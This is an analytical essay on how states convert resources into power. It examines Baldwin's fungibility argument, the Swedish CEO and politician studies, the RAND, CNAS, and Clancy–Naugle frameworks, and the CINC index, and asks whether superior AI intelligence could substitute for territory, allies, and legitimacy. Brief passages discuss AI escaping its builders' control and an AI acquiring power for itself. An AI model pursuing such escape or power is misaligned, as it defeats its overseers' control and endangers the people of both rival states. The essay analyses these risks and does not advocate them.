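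Google has two thresholds for machine-learning research. A model crosses the first if it *can* automate a research team's work, and the second only if people have used it and AI progress has sped up substantially as a result. The first can give earlier warning, but the second includes the conversion of capability into results. Google expects such acceleration to come more from systems of models built into workflows than from a model alone. Most tests are closer to the first threshold. The AI Security Institute cautions that even a perfect score on its replication benchmark would not necessarily mean a model could replicate itself.

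## Fungibility: whether one kind of power can do the work of another

Lists of cognitive skills leave out territory, population, legitimacy and allies. This omission matters less if skill can substitute for them. Economists call a good fungible if one unit can replace another without loss. Scholars of international relations use the word more loosely, for how easily a resource that works for one purpose also works for another. Money is the standard example, because the same banknote can buy a meal or a haircut. Most state resources are much less adaptable than money.

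### The paradox of unrealized power

Predictions that the side with more resources will prevail often fail, a pattern that Baldwin called the "paradox of unrealized power" in 1979. His examples included the American defeat in Vietnam and the influence of tiny Israel over US foreign policy.

One explanation is that the stronger side played its cards badly. People said, for instance, that the Arab states had tanks but didn't know how to use them. Baldwin preferred to say that the player "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". On this view, the stronger side may have made no mistake, and the analyst was wrong to assume that resources useful in one contest would be just as useful in another.

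Baldwin gave two reasons for this preference. One, which Guzzini also raises, was that an analyst can defend any failed estimate of power by blaming the country's leaders. Baldwin imagined an analyst who rates a country as powerful because it is rich in two-headed goats and smog, then blames unskilled leaders when it loses the Third World War. He proposed including the chance of successful conversion in the estimate from the start.

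His other reason was that blaming the player draws attention away from the other side. Suppose A threatens to beat B, and B still refuses to obey. An analyst who looks only at A will suspect that the threat was clumsy, but if B is a masochist, no threat of a beating could have worked. The effect of a resource therefore depends on what the person it is used on wants and fears.

These are good reasons for analysts to check whether the resources suited the task before they blame anyone for using them badly. They do not show that poor use is rare, and a campaign can have unsuitable resources and also use them badly.

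The difference matters a great deal for arguments about superior intelligence, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an actor's resources suit a task so well that a perfect strategy would succeed 90 per cent of the time, but the actor's own strategy succeeds only 45 per cent of the time. A flawless strategist would add 45 percentage points to the chance of success. If the resources suit the task so badly that even a perfect strategy would succeed only 10 per cent of the time, the same proportional improvement raises the chance from 5 per cent to 10, and the actor would still fail 90 per cent of the time.

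To do better, the strategist might have to acquire other resources, find a new use for the existing ones, or shift the contest to an issue on which they matter. All of these take time, and many need someone else's consent. In the *Pueblo* case, crews would have needed time to replace the aircraft's nuclear bombs with conventional ones. A planner with more foresight might have kept some aircraft ready with conventional bombs.

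An actor cannot solve the problem by collecting every resource in case of need, because some resources do harm in the wrong setting. More money is nearly always better, but more of a particular political resource may not be. Baldwin observes that a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened the voters with nuclear attack would certainly lose. A state that prepares to dominate the world by force may find it harder to win sympathy, and one that prepares to live without trade weakens its bargaining position in trade talks.

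### No currency in politics

Some resources are more adaptable than others. Baldwin expected money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats and promises to be useful in most situations, and hula hoops in very few. But he thought no political resource was nearly as fungible as money is in a market. The owner of an oilfield can sell it and use the money to build a factory, but a government that can deter a nuclear attack has no comparable way to exchange that ability for the leadership of the developing world.

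Guzzini builds on an argument that the French sociologist Raymond Aron made in the early 1960s. In an economy, money is both a common standard of value and something people accept in exchange for other things. Economists can put someone's competing aims on a single scale because buyers and sellers already do so every day. Politics has nothing that serves either function. Guzzini concludes that nobody can add up a state's military, economic and diplomatic resources into one total that holds across different disputes, because those resources have no prices.

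If so, the formulas in Höhn's catalogue have a problem that better data cannot fix. Baldwin calls the lack of a common denominator "a real-world constraint to be lived with" rather than a flaw in method. The Soviet Union, for example, drained its economy to build up its armed forces. In a later handbook chapter, *Power and International Relations*, Baldwin points out that Soviet military power may have risen partly because Soviet economic power was falling, and asks how anyone could calculate the net effect.

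According to Guzzini, Robert Art, an American scholar of military force, answered that even without an exact measure, leaders sometimes form a rough idea of one another's strength and bargain on that basis. Guzzini replies that the value of a resource then depends on a convention among governments, which lasts only as long as they agree on it.

That reply is weaker than it seems, because the value of paper money also rests on convention. Money differs from power in what supports the convention. Millions of sales a day show what a dollar will buy, and courts enforce debts in dollars. Governments make far fewer bargains, each over different things, and no court enforces a standard value for a resource such as an aircraft carrier.

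### The dispute over force

Theorists who want to rank states must get around this difficulty. The best known of them, Kenneth Waltz, founded neorealism, which explains much of what states do by the distribution of capabilities among them. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he argued that economic, military and other capabilities "cannot be sectored and separately weighed". In his view, a state's rank depends on how it scores on all of these together: population and territory, resources, economy, military strength, and political stability and competence.

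Baldwin objects that Waltz gives no argument for this and never explains what the scores measure. He suspects that the unstated standard is the ability to win wars. He also doubts that governments assess one another's overall capability. Defence ministries plan for particular contingencies, and it seems far-fetched that American officials spend much time working out how capable Canada is in general.

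Waltz's rough ranking can support claims about averages. Baldwin himself accepts that, other things being equal, a country with a large economy is likely to influence more people on more matters than a country with a small one. Waltz later wrote that the stronger get their way more often than the weaker, though not always. But the ranking is a poor guide to any single contest, which is usually what a government wants to know about.

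Art (1996) argued more specifically, in *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force*, that military power affects matters with no obvious connection to fighting. *Evaluating the Fungibility of Information Power* (2012), a post from the Washington think tank CNAS, summarises his case with the example of the Persian Gulf. The United States protects the Gulf and the Saudi ruling family, and has gained economically in return. It does not have to seize any oil, because those it protects are willing to give something for their security.

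The post cautions that although military deployments can shape the security of a whole region, even an invasion of Iran could not guarantee a government that America liked. The Saudi bargain also depended on the Saudi rulers' fear of their enemies, and the United States would have gained much less by offering protection to a government that felt safe.

Baldwin answered Art in *Force, Fungibility, and Influence* (1999). One idea he disputed there, and again in the handbook chapter, is that power becomes more fungible as a state acquires more of it. He attributes this idea to both Art and Waltz. Fungibility concerns the uses of a given amount, so although a rich person can buy more things than a poor one, the rich person's dollar is no more fungible.

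Baldwin is right about the word "fungibility", but much of Art's argument still holds. A state with ample forces can protect several clients at once and ask each for something different, while a state that can barely defend its own borders has no protection to offer. Having more force can therefore spread a state's influence over many fields without making force any more like money.

Comparisons between force and other instruments also tend to make force look more effective than it is, because force is usually given easier tasks. *Inter-nation influence revisited* (Baldwin, 1971) points out that states mostly use military threats to deter others from doing what they probably would not have done anyway, and mostly use economic sanctions to compel others to do something unlikely. Scholars at the time cited nuclear deterrence as a success and the sanctions against Rhodesia, a breakaway British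 colony under white minority rule, as a failure.

Counting wins can be misleading, as Baldwin's numbers show. One state raises the probability that another will comply from 0.1 to 0.9, but fails through bad luck. A different state raises it from 0.8 to 0.9 and succeeds. By Dahl's measure, the change in probability, the state that failed exercised eight times as much power (0.8 against 0.1), but a tally of wins would credit only the state that succeeded.

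### Is intelligence an exception?

Art ranked wealth and political skill as a state's most versatile assets, ahead of military power. A skilled leader can win public support for a trade agreement as well as for a war. If Art is right, an advanced AI's most abundant resource, skill, might also be its most fungible.

Whether a material is a resource depends on what people know, as Jablonsky's examples of iron ore and oil illustrate. Research can find uses for both oil and uranium, but having more oil does not by itself reveal a use for uranium. Intelligence can therefore raise the value of resources that an actor already holds.

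Intelligence can also help an actor acquire the resources it lacks. An actor without money can look for something to sell, and one without friends can work out what potential allies want. Information, which Baldwin places among the more fungible resources, is largely a product of thinking. An intelligent actor may also recognise that its resources are unsuited to a particular contest, and withdraw. But intelligence is more like skill in trading than like money. Others do not accept it as payment, but it is very valuable to an actor with goods to trade and a market to trade in.

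Baldwin treats skill as "just another resource", so it too should work better in some settings than in others and may sometimes do harm. For example, people may refuse to sign agreements with a negotiator known for outwitting others. Cline's formula doesn't account for this variation. Baldwin reports that Cline gave American strategy a single score of 0.3 and Soviet strategy a single score of 0.8, whatever the government's purpose.

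The CNAS post examines whether espionage, deception and attacks on computer networks, which are close to applied intelligence, are as versatile as force, and it reaches a mixed verdict. Deception helped the Soviet Union destroy a German army group in Belorussia in 1944, but a huge Soviet army did the fighting. The covert operation that overthrew Iran's government in 1953 was possible only because powerful Iranians were receptive to it. Saddam Hussein tried to look dangerous to Iran while hiding the truth about his weapons from everyone else, and the ambiguity helped persuade the United States to remove him.

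These cases fit the view that cleverness multiplies other resources but cannot replace them. However, they are a few examples chosen to make an argument, and all the deceivers were human. The post also dates from 2012, and far more of the world's money and machinery now depends on software, so skill with computers can affect more things.

A different objection is that the claim may be empty. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers, proposed an influential definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007): intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In mathematical form, the intelligence Υ of an agent π is

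Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

μ is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so the simplest environments count most.

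On this definition, intelligence must be fungible, because an agent that succeeded at only one kind of task would have little of it. Art's claim about political skill has the same weakness, since people call leaders politically skilled when they succeed in many fields. Guzzini (1993), in *Structural power*, describes a similar circular argument in older writing on power, which explained outcomes by who had more power and then judged who had more power by the outcomes.

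A high score under this definition also doesn't guarantee that an agent can get its way in a particular situation. The formula adds up success across unlike situations, which Aron and Baldwin thought impossible in politics. It does this by giving more weight to environments with shorter descriptions, regardless of how much anyone cares about them. An agent could therefore earn a very high score and still fail in one complicated environment, such as a province whose people distrust it.

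Testing whether cognitive ability leads to success requires measuring that ability independently of success. Psychologists can do this for people. Since Charles Spearman's work in 1904, they have repeatedly found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so mental ability is fairly fungible between mental tasks. Sweden has unusually good data on the separate question of whether it also brings people into positions of command.

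### What Swedish conscripts show

For decades Sweden required nearly all young men to take a military enlistment test at about age 18. It measured cognitive ability, and a psychologist interviewed each man to judge qualities such as persistence and emotional stability. The men in the sample were tested long before they had careers, so career success could not have influenced their scores.

Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, linked the results for more than a million men to records of who later ran Swedish companies. The median chief executive of a large company was in about the top 17 per cent of the population for cognitive ability. On a normal curve, that is a little under one standard deviation above the mean, or an IQ of about 114. He was in about the top 5 per cent for cognitive ability, the psychologist's rating and height combined. The inclusion of height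 suggests that people do not follow leaders for their reasoning alone.

The scores are good but not rare. Among a million men, 170,000 are in the top 17 per cent, and very few of them run a large company. Adams and colleagues found that managers with a better combination of traits than the median large-company chief executive outnumbered those chief executives by more than a hundred to one.

Ability can multiply a man's chance of becoming a chief executive yet add very little to it. If half of these chief executives come from the top 17 per cent in ability, men in that group are about five times as likely as other men to reach the job. If one man in 5,000 reaches it, the chance is about 0.059 per cent for the able group and 0.012 per cent for the others. Even if ability caused the whole difference, Dahl's M would be about 0.0005.

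Politicians show a similar pattern. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) studied all of Sweden's municipal politicians and members of parliament, using military enlistment scores for the men. Politicians scored above the population they represented, and their scores tended to rise with the level of office. Male members of parliament averaged roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation above the mean for cognitive ability, though doctors scored higher still. The politicians' advantage remained after accounting for family background, so it does not simply reflect able children often having well-connected parents.

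About one man in four scores at least two-thirds of a standard deviation above the mean. Sweden has about four million adult men, so roughly a million of them are at least as able, by this measure, as the average man in parliament, which has 349 seats.

The two studies give modest support to the idea that cognitive ability is fungible. The same test predicts success in business and in politics, two fields that reward different behaviour. But most people with the ability never gain a position of power, so ability alone is not enough. Luck, ambition, contacts and other people's choices must account for much of the rest.

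### Why human differences are a weak guide

Many able people do not hold high office partly because there are few such offices. A company has one chief executive, so if a hundred managers are equally suitable, ninety-nine will not get the job, however much ability matters. The same scarcity would constrain several AI systems of similar ability, and their owners, but not an actor far ahead of every rival.

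Many able people also never seek such positions. A doctor with a higher score than a member of parliament may prefer medicine. The studies record who held a position, but a test of power in Dahl's sense would also need to record who sought one and failed. The low numbers here therefore do not show that a determined and very able actor would do badly.

The data also cover a narrow range of ability. The average Swede and the median large-company chief executive differ by about one standard deviation, and the enlistment test reported cognitive ability on a nine-point scale whose top grade covers about the top 4 per cent. The scores therefore show little about the effects of exceptional ability, even among people. They also only rank people, so an IQ of 140 doesn't mean twice the ability of an IQ of 70, and extrapolating from the conscripts to a machine far above any of them would have no clear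 meaning.

The conscripts who took enlistment tests all had one body and the same number of hours in a day, and none could make a thousand copies of himself to work on different problems at once. A superhuman system might not have these limits, which suggests that human studies understate what superior cognition could do.

Other differences point the opposite way. Every man in the Swedish samples could open a bank account, sign a contract and own shares, and citizens could stand for parliament. Colleagues and voters could meet him, and the law protected him from being killed. The studies measure what extra ability adds for people who already have these advantages, and include no one who had ability alone.

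## Frameworks that assess how states convert resources

Institutions matter for states as they did for the able men in the Swedish studies, because a government gains little from a clever population it cannot tax or organise. In a framework published by the research institute RAND in 2000, Tellis and colleagues tried to set out what an analyst would have to examine to judge how well a country turns its resources into power. The US Army paid for the work, which was meant to help intelligence analysts identify countries that might become rivals on the scale of the United States.

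### Three realms of power

Older indices treated a country as a container of resources. Tellis and colleagues looked inside the container and divided national power into three realms, which they considered equally important:

- National resources: technology, enterprise, human resources, capital and physical resources.
- National performance: external constraints, the infrastructural capacity of the state, and ideational resources.
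- Military capability: strategic resources, conversion capability and combat proficiency.

The diagram by Tellis and colleagues puts a plus sign between resources and performance and an equals sign before military capability, but their text describes something closer to a cycle. Most modern resources exist only because a government or society has already acted, for example by training engineers or protecting investors' property. The government then uses those resources to maintain itself and to build armed forces. Tellis and colleagues also hold that converting a society's advances into power takes at least a "minimally efficient state", whereas a plus sign would imply that a country with superb resources and no working government could still be fairly strong.

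Technology comes first on the list because of a theory about how great powers rise. The theory builds on the economist Joseph Schumpeter's idea that important innovations tend to arrive in clusters. A cluster creates a new leading sector, whose unusually high profits let the country where it began grow rich faster than its rivals. The wealth pays for armed forces, which protect an international order that suits the country's trade. The political scientists George Modelski and William Thompson traced such sectors from Genoa's Black Sea trade through Portuguese spices and British steam power to American electronics.

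Tellis and colleagues list only states that became leading powers, so their list cannot show how often a country led an important industry and gained little from it. An episode of the podcast ChinaTalk presents a rival theory, in which long-run growth comes from spreading a general-purpose technology through the whole economy. If that is right, the country that builds the best AI could fall behind one that uses ordinary AI more widely. Tellis and colleagues partly allow for this, since they expect other countries to copy any innovation eventually and count the spread of innovations within a society as one of its resources.

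### One technology from laboratory to fleet

A hypothetical country wants to find enemy ships far from its coast and hit them with missiles. It needs sensors, computers that can pick out a ship from the noise, and links that carry the ship's position to a missile crew. All of these belong to information and communications technology, which Tellis and colleagues considered the leading sector of the time.

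An analyst would start by grading the country's control over the technology, according to whether it makes the equipment itself, hosts foreign-owned factories that make it, buys it abroad, does applied research on it, or only studies the theory. A country that buys its sensors can build a good network in peacetime but lose its supplier when war breaks out. The analyst would then grade technologies that might lead the economy later, such as biotechnology, and those with direct military uses. There are many military technologies to grade. An official American list from 1992 included about 2,060 technologies of military significance, 656 of which were considered critical for advanced weapons.

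Under enterprise, the analyst compares how much a society invents with how much it puts into production, since a country can file many patents and build few prototypes. The measures of human resources and capital are more familiar, although Tellis and colleagues also ask what share of the economy comes from knowledge-producing industries. They give physical resources the least attention. They thought world trade had made a country's own minerals much less important, as long as markets kept working. They still advised checking what a country could obtain in a crisis, and the materials they singled out included gallium arsenide, for fast circuits, and germanium, for night vision and optical communications. China began restricting exports of both gallium and germanium in 2023, which supports their advice more than their general optimism about markets.

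National performance determines whether the country will build the network. It begins with external constraints, chiefly danger from abroad. A hostile fleet nearby gives the government a reason to pay for the network, while without such a threat the finance ministry may prefer to fund hospitals. Tellis and colleagues cite nineteenth-century China as an example of what can happen to a state that ignores such pressure. They also claim, more boldly, that every country will seek superiority, because a rival may grow and matching it is therefore never enough. This is hard to reconcile with Canada, which does not try to match the United States Army. The more modest claim that threatened states try harder fits Mack's explanation of why the Vietnamese communists mobilised much more fully than the Americans.

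Infrastructural capacity is the state's ability to govern itself and its society, which Tellis and colleagues call self-control and social control. They look at whether people accept the state as legitimate, how far it reaches into society, and how many resources it can extract for its own purposes. For example, a missile network might take ten years to build, and a government that cannot collect taxes reliably could run out of money before finishing it.

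Ideational resources concern how rationally a country behaves. Instrumental rationality is choosing means that suit the ends. A navy that buys battleships out of habit when it needs sensors shows too little of this kind of rationality. Substantive rationality concerns the ends themselves, especially how committed a society is to wealth and power.

None of this requires a strong central government. A well-known classification describes the United States as having both a weak state and a weak society, so its power is a counterexample to the idea that strength depends on centralisation. Tellis and colleagues cite research that found no systematic relationship between political centralisation and national power. Centralised decision-making is nevertheless commonly seen as a Chinese strength, and *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the Chinese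 strengths that Europe lacks. It may well speed up the building of power stations, but the older research gives little reason to expect it to produce national power by itself.

### Conversion capability

The strategic resources that the armed forces receive are a budget, recruits, bases, research and testing institutions, an arms industry, and stocks of weapons. The invented country could have all of these and its missiles could still miss every ship. Tellis and colleagues use the term "conversion capability" for whatever turns these resources into an effective force, and they divide it into five parts. The missile network is an example of why each part could matter.

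*Threats and strategy.* A navy can decide what to buy if it knows which enemy it faces and has a plan for stopping it. If the country's commanders cannot agree whether the threat comes from the sea or from across the land border, they are likely to split the money between the two and end up with an incomplete network.

*Civil-military relations.* A ruler who fears a coup has good reason to keep the services apart so that officers cannot unite against the government. But this separation makes it harder to run the network, which works only if the air force's sensors continuously feed data to the navy's missiles. Officers who fear their political leaders may also hide failed tests, and the government would then go to war with a false idea of what its weapons can do.

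Foreign military ties build skill through joint exercises, where officers learn things no manual contains by watching a more experienced force use similar equipment. An ally may also share satellite data, but it can later withdraw that data, so these ties also create dependence.

*Doctrine, training and organisation.* Doctrine is a force's agreed way of fighting. If it requires an admiral to approve every shot, the target may move out of range before permission arrives. Daniels and Chang give the usual historical example of the German army between the world wars, which developed a new way of using motor vehicles and radios and gained its advantage largely by reorganising itself around them.

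*Capacity for innovation.* An enemy who loses a few ships will try jamming, decoys and new routes, and the network will become less effective unless its operators can keep adapting it. Daniels and Chang suggest that medium-sized powers can sometimes adopt innovations faster than large ones in periods of rapid change.

Some invented numbers show how much one weak step can lower the success rate of a whole operation. Suppose a missile strike on a ship has four steps: a sensor detects the ship, the data reach the missile crew, a commander gives permission in time, and the missile hits. If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the strike succeeds about 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴). If permission arrives in time only 30 per cent of the time, the strike's success rate falls to about 22 per cent. A perfect sensor would then raise it to 24 per cent, while a change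 of doctrine that doubled the rate of timely permission would raise it to 44 per cent.

A very capable AI could help with several of these parts by drafting better doctrine, running realistic training and spotting the enemy's decoys. It could also authorize fire within a second if commanders let it. It would have more trouble persuading a frightened ruler to trust the air force.

The final output is combat proficiency, which Tellis and colleagues assess separately on land, at sea and in the air. They judge a force by the most complex operations it can carry out with its available technology, doctrine and organisation. On such a scale, a navy that can hit a moving ship using another service's data ranks well above one that can only shell a coast.

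### Why there is no score

Tellis and colleagues do not weight the parts of their framework or calculate a total. They thought it would be extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to devise coherent weights that were valid for every country. They wanted to help specialists study a few countries closely, one at a time, and expected each specialist to decide how much each part mattered in a given case.

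Their review of earlier indices also made them doubt that more calculation would help. Indices built from many variables ranked countries in much the same order as indices built from one, with the same great powers at the top whichever variables were used. This is probably because large countries are large in most respects, so ranking them by steel production, population or army size gives similar lists. Such a list may be accurate, but it explains little about why one country is stronger than another.

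Leaving out the score avoids the false precision of Cline's formula, but two specialists can then fill in the same template for the same country and reach opposite conclusions, with no rule to settle which is right. The framework also has dozens of indicators, so an analyst can always find a low one to explain a defeat. This is Guzzini's complaint about "conversion failure", and a longer list of possible failures makes the problem worse. Tellis and colleagues compromise a little with an appendix that picks out the most important indicators, and they accept that readers may treat the selection as a set of implicit weights.

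### What a focus on war omits

Tellis and colleagues define national power as a country's capacity to pursue strategic goals through purposeful action. This covers much more than fighting, but combat is the final element of their framework because, they reason, no authority stands above states, so armed force is the last resort in any dispute. They focus mainly on conventional forces because nuclear weapons are of little use except when a nation's survival is at stake.

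The framework follows the chain from resources to results only as far as usable instruments. It leaves out influence on others and the results that follow from it. For example, the American forces in Vietnam could carry out very complex operations and would have scored well for combat proficiency, but an analyst would not have learned from the measures in the military realm that the government in Saigon could not stand alone.

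The framework's final stage also has no separate place for economic pressure or control of supplies. The Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, which gives it more influence over AI than the size of its army would suggest. Tellis and colleagues treat such industries as a foundation for military strength, so the framework does not record the power a country would exercise by using them directly, through refusing to sell.

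These frameworks also assume that countries will remain the most important actors on questions of order and government, ahead of individuals and private organisations. They therefore count an AI company only as part of its country's resources, and they leave out any AI acting for itself.

### New elements, new weights and new goals

A template of this kind lists the resources that matter at the time of writing. Daniels and Chang considered how a major technology changes that list. In 2021 they criticised treating AI as something that makes every aircraft and business perhaps ten per cent better, so that the fastest adopter wins. They preferred to see a great innovation as a change in the environment, to which states adapt well or badly. Such a change can make former handicaps useful and deprive old strengths of their value.

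Innovations can add elements of power, as nuclear weapons did with uranium, and change the weights of old ones. They can also change what states want. Before the Industrial Revolution, farming and manufacturing improved so slowly that seizing land was a primary way for a group to become richer and safer. Industrial states could also grow by applying new technology at home. They still wanted wealth and security, but they depended less on conquest to get them.

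This is a useful addition to the RAND framework, which largely assumes that states pursue wealth and military power. If AI made electricity and chips more valuable to a government than a large workforce, a populous province might be less worth fighting for than one with a few dams. An analyst who assumed the old aims would then misjudge what rival states were preparing to do. The example is speculative, and Daniels and Chang offered their own ideas as early thinking.

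They made their technical forecasts before AI chatbots were widely used. They cited an OpenAI estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown nearly twelvefold a year, a rate that could not have lasted long. They also told armed forces to build systems for labelling and cleaning data. That suited supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have marked with the right answer. The large language models that followed learn first from huge amounts of unlabelled text, so labelled data lost some of its importance within a few years. For the same reason, their related suggestion that the need for data might favour authoritarian states, because they already watch their citizens closely, needs rethinking.

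Daniels and Chang's expectation that access to computing power would become an element of national power has held up better. Negele and colleagues name export controls on advanced chips among the signs that AI has become a central field of competition between states. The mixed record supports Daniels and Chang's general argument, since it shows that weights change quickly, but it also means that any list of weights, including theirs, may be out of date by the time a government has acted on it.

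### Five mechanisms and their limits

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, is about competition between the United States and China. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks. The study assumes that AGI exists or soon will, and considers what a government could do with it. It does not forecast when anyone will build it.

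A state with AGI would not automatically become dominant. It would have to apply AGI to particular valuable tasks, and AGI would have to do them more cost-effectively than other methods. A customs service that can already check a container for $5 gains nothing from an AGI that checks it equally well for $8. According to CNAS, converting capability into power could prove unworkable in some cases. The study identifies five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance between the two countries, each limited by the steps needed to turn capability into power.

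The most obvious gains from AGI are in economic growth and productive capacity. An AGI could design products and run offices, but factories and power lines take time to build however good the plans are. A country whose firms are slow to adopt AI would also gain little.

AI could also give a state influence over the world's information. If people in a hundred countries relied on one state's AI for news and advice, that state could shape what they believed. Other governments can block a foreign system or support a competing one, and users may leave a system that they catch manipulating them. CNAS expects states to compete for this influence and advises the United States to offer other countries an alternative compatible with democracy.

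AGI could also produce new military capabilities. The problem that Tellis and colleagues described applies to these too, because an armed force still has to buy a new weapon, train with it and change its doctrine.

The fourth mechanism is large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which AI systems act against the intentions of the people who built or own them. A state may then lose power by building AGI. It is hard to say how much its rival would gain, since an AI that escapes control in one country might do equal damage in the other.

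Finally, AGI could make a country richer but harder to govern if many people lost their jobs or their trust in one another. In the terms of the RAND framework, AGI would then raise national resources but lower national performance, so resources alone would not show whether the country had become stronger. CNAS recommends programmes to cushion such political effects.

The last two mechanisms set CNAS apart from most accounts of AI and power, which discuss how much a state would gain. CNAS also pays more attention to uncertainty about who has what. The study divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. But AGI may arrive gradually or in secret, and then neither government would know which phase it was in, so a state might attack to prevent a lead that did not exist. The study advises Washington to prepare to copy or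 steal the technology if China develops it first, which makes sense only if a lead can be short.

CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that the Chinese AI community is not focused on it in the way Silicon Valley is, so China may not be competing for the same goal. A country that concentrated on using less capable AI widely might do well even if another country reached AGI first. According to the ChinaTalk episode, however, China has been worse at spreading technologies than at inventing them.

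### The loops behind AI sovereignty

All of these uses of AI need hardware, and *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models how a state obtains it. AI sovereignty is the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. The paper uses system dynamics, a method for representing a problem as quantities that raise or lower one another, often after a delay, and identifying the feedback loops among them.

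The model adds up a country's computing capacity from its accelerators, the specialised chips that do AI calculations. These sit in cabinets, which fill data centres. Clancy and Naugle express the national total in zettaFLOPS, where one zettaFLOPS is a billion trillion calculations a second. By their figures, a cabinet of 32 Nvidia H100 chips supplies 128 petaFLOPS. A zettaFLOPS is a million petaFLOPS, so reaching one takes about 7,800 cabinets, or 250,000 chips.

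In the central loop, growth in AI raises demand for chips, electricity and water. When demand exceeds what the country has, the shortage prompts investment, and the new capacity allows AI to grow again. If the investment is too small or too late, the shortage reduces the demand that would have justified the investment. The same loop applies to data sets and skilled workers.

A country with enough chips for 100 data centres, water for 80 and electricity for 60 can run only 60, and doubling its supply of chips would not let it run any more. Inputs also take different amounts of time to obtain. If chips arrive in one year but power stations take five, a government that waits for an electricity shortage before building will have idle chips for years. Clancy and Naugle expect growth to follow an S-shaped curve, fast while resources are plentiful and then levelling off as the country reaches its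 limits.

A state can raise those limits by using foreign models, renting foreign data centres or recruiting foreign engineers, but it then depends on people who can cut it off. Clancy and Naugle measure this dependence by the fraction of the resources in use that the state controls, so a country that uses 10 zettaFLOPS and controls 4 of them has a sovereignty of 0.4.

Rivalry adds another loop, in which a government sees an adversary's AI growing and invests more, the adversary responds, and an arms race may begin. Either side can also damage the other's inputs. On 1 March 2026 Iran deliberately struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged another in Bahrain, causing outages across the region. A state could do similar harm more quietly through cyberattacks, or by stirring up local anger against the power and water projects that data centres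 need. The drones were cheap compared with what they hit, which suggests that a lead in AI could be expensive to build and fairly easy to reduce. The lead would be equally vulnerable if an AI system held it for itself, since the system would need the same data centres.

The model's weakness is its measure of success. Clancy and Naugle assume that computing power determines national power in AI, though they also count a country's advanced models. Two countries with 10 zettaFLOPS each would then be about equal, even if one used its computing power to design medicines and weapons and the other to place advertisements. This repeats Kitchen's vehicle fallacy by mistaking computing power for power itself. Their comparison with air forces shows the same omission, since it counts aircraft, generations of aircraft, and the ability to build them but hardly considers pilots or doctrine.

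### Where each framework puts the bottleneck

| Framework | Likeliest place for conversion to fail | What it assesses at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Tellis and colleagues | An ineffective state, or a military that cannot use what it receives | Ability to fight complex conventional wars |
| Daniels and Chang | Organisations that do not adapt when the elements of power change | Ability to get what a state wants, relative to rivals |
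| CNAS | Finding valuable tasks that AGI does cost-effectively, and surviving its side effects | The balance of wealth, power and influence between two states |
| Clancy and Naugle | The scarcest physical or human input | Computing power and advanced models |

Europe shows how much the choice of framework matters. It hosts only 5 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Negele and colleagues, and pays much more for electricity than the United States. Anyone using Clancy and Naugle's model would start there and recommend power stations and data centres. Negele and colleagues also found that European adoption of AI was probably somewhat behind America's. This would worry a reader of CNAS more, because extra computing power does little for firms that do not use it. Tellis and colleagues would focus instead on how Europe has responded to external pressure. Such pressure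 is supposed to make states build up their strength, yet the response of the EU and its members to Russia's invasion of Ukraine remains fragmented. If that fragmentation is the main obstacle, buying more chips might add little to Europe's power.

These diagnoses can all be true, since a chain can have several weak links. But their remedies compete for money, and the frameworks offer no way to identify the weakest link. All of them rest on expert judgement. Tellis and colleagues called their work a "first cut", CNAS describes its own method as "informed speculation", and Negele and colleagues reviewed about 300 documents. Clancy and Naugle chose the shapes of their curves by judgement and have yet to turn their model into a simulation, although a 2026 RAND simulation quantifies the related question of whether an AI lead lasts.

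The four frameworks agree that resources do not become power automatically, but this agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Their designers had all read much the same history, and each began by assuming that something comes between resources and power. A real test would require predicting, for a dozen countries, which step in the conversion will fail and by when, and later checking those predictions against what happened.

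## How well power indices predict wars and disputes

Nobody has run that test on the frameworks. Political scientists have run an easier one on simpler measures of power, by checking after the event whether the side with the higher score won. Most of them use the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) from the Correlates of War project, whose researchers began assembling the data in the 1960s. The current edition, *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, covers 1816 to 2022.

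### How CINC works

CINC combines six figures for each state: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. For each of these, researchers divide the state's figure by the world total for that year. The score is the average of the six shares:

CINC = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆) / 6

Suppose a country has 20 per cent of the world's people, 16 per cent of its city-dwellers, 10 per cent of its steel, 8 per cent of its energy use, 12 per cent of its soldiers and 6 per cent of its military spending. Its score is the average of these six shares, which is 12 per cent, or 0.12. To compare two countries, researchers usually divide the first one's score by the sum of both scores. They call the result the capability ratio. Against an opponent that scores 0.04, this country's ratio is 0.12/0.16, or 0.75.

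Unlike Cline's index, CINC has no term for will or strategy that someone could adjust after a defeat to fit the result. But three of its six components count people, so populous countries score high even when they are poor. For 2007 China scored about 0.20 and the United States 0.14, although the United States spent several times as much on its armed forces. Steel still counts for a sixth of the score, the same weight it has for the age of battleships. Correlates of War also warns that the quality of the data varies greatly between states and years. An earlier edition recorded 15.2 million Russian soldiers in 2000 instead of about one million. Correcting that one entry, out of some 72,000, cut Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05.

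### Gross and net power

Michael Beckley (2018) argues in *The Power of Nations* that CINC and gross domestic product (GDP) share a more basic fault. Both measure gross power, which includes resources that a country must use up just to keep going. Net power is what remains after subtracting production, welfare and security costs. Production costs are the inputs a country consumes in creating its wealth and weapons. Welfare costs are what it spends to keep its people fed, healthy and educated, and security costs are what it spends to keep order at home and guard its own territory. For example, a soldier needed to keep order in a restless province counts fully in CINC but is not free to fight abroad.

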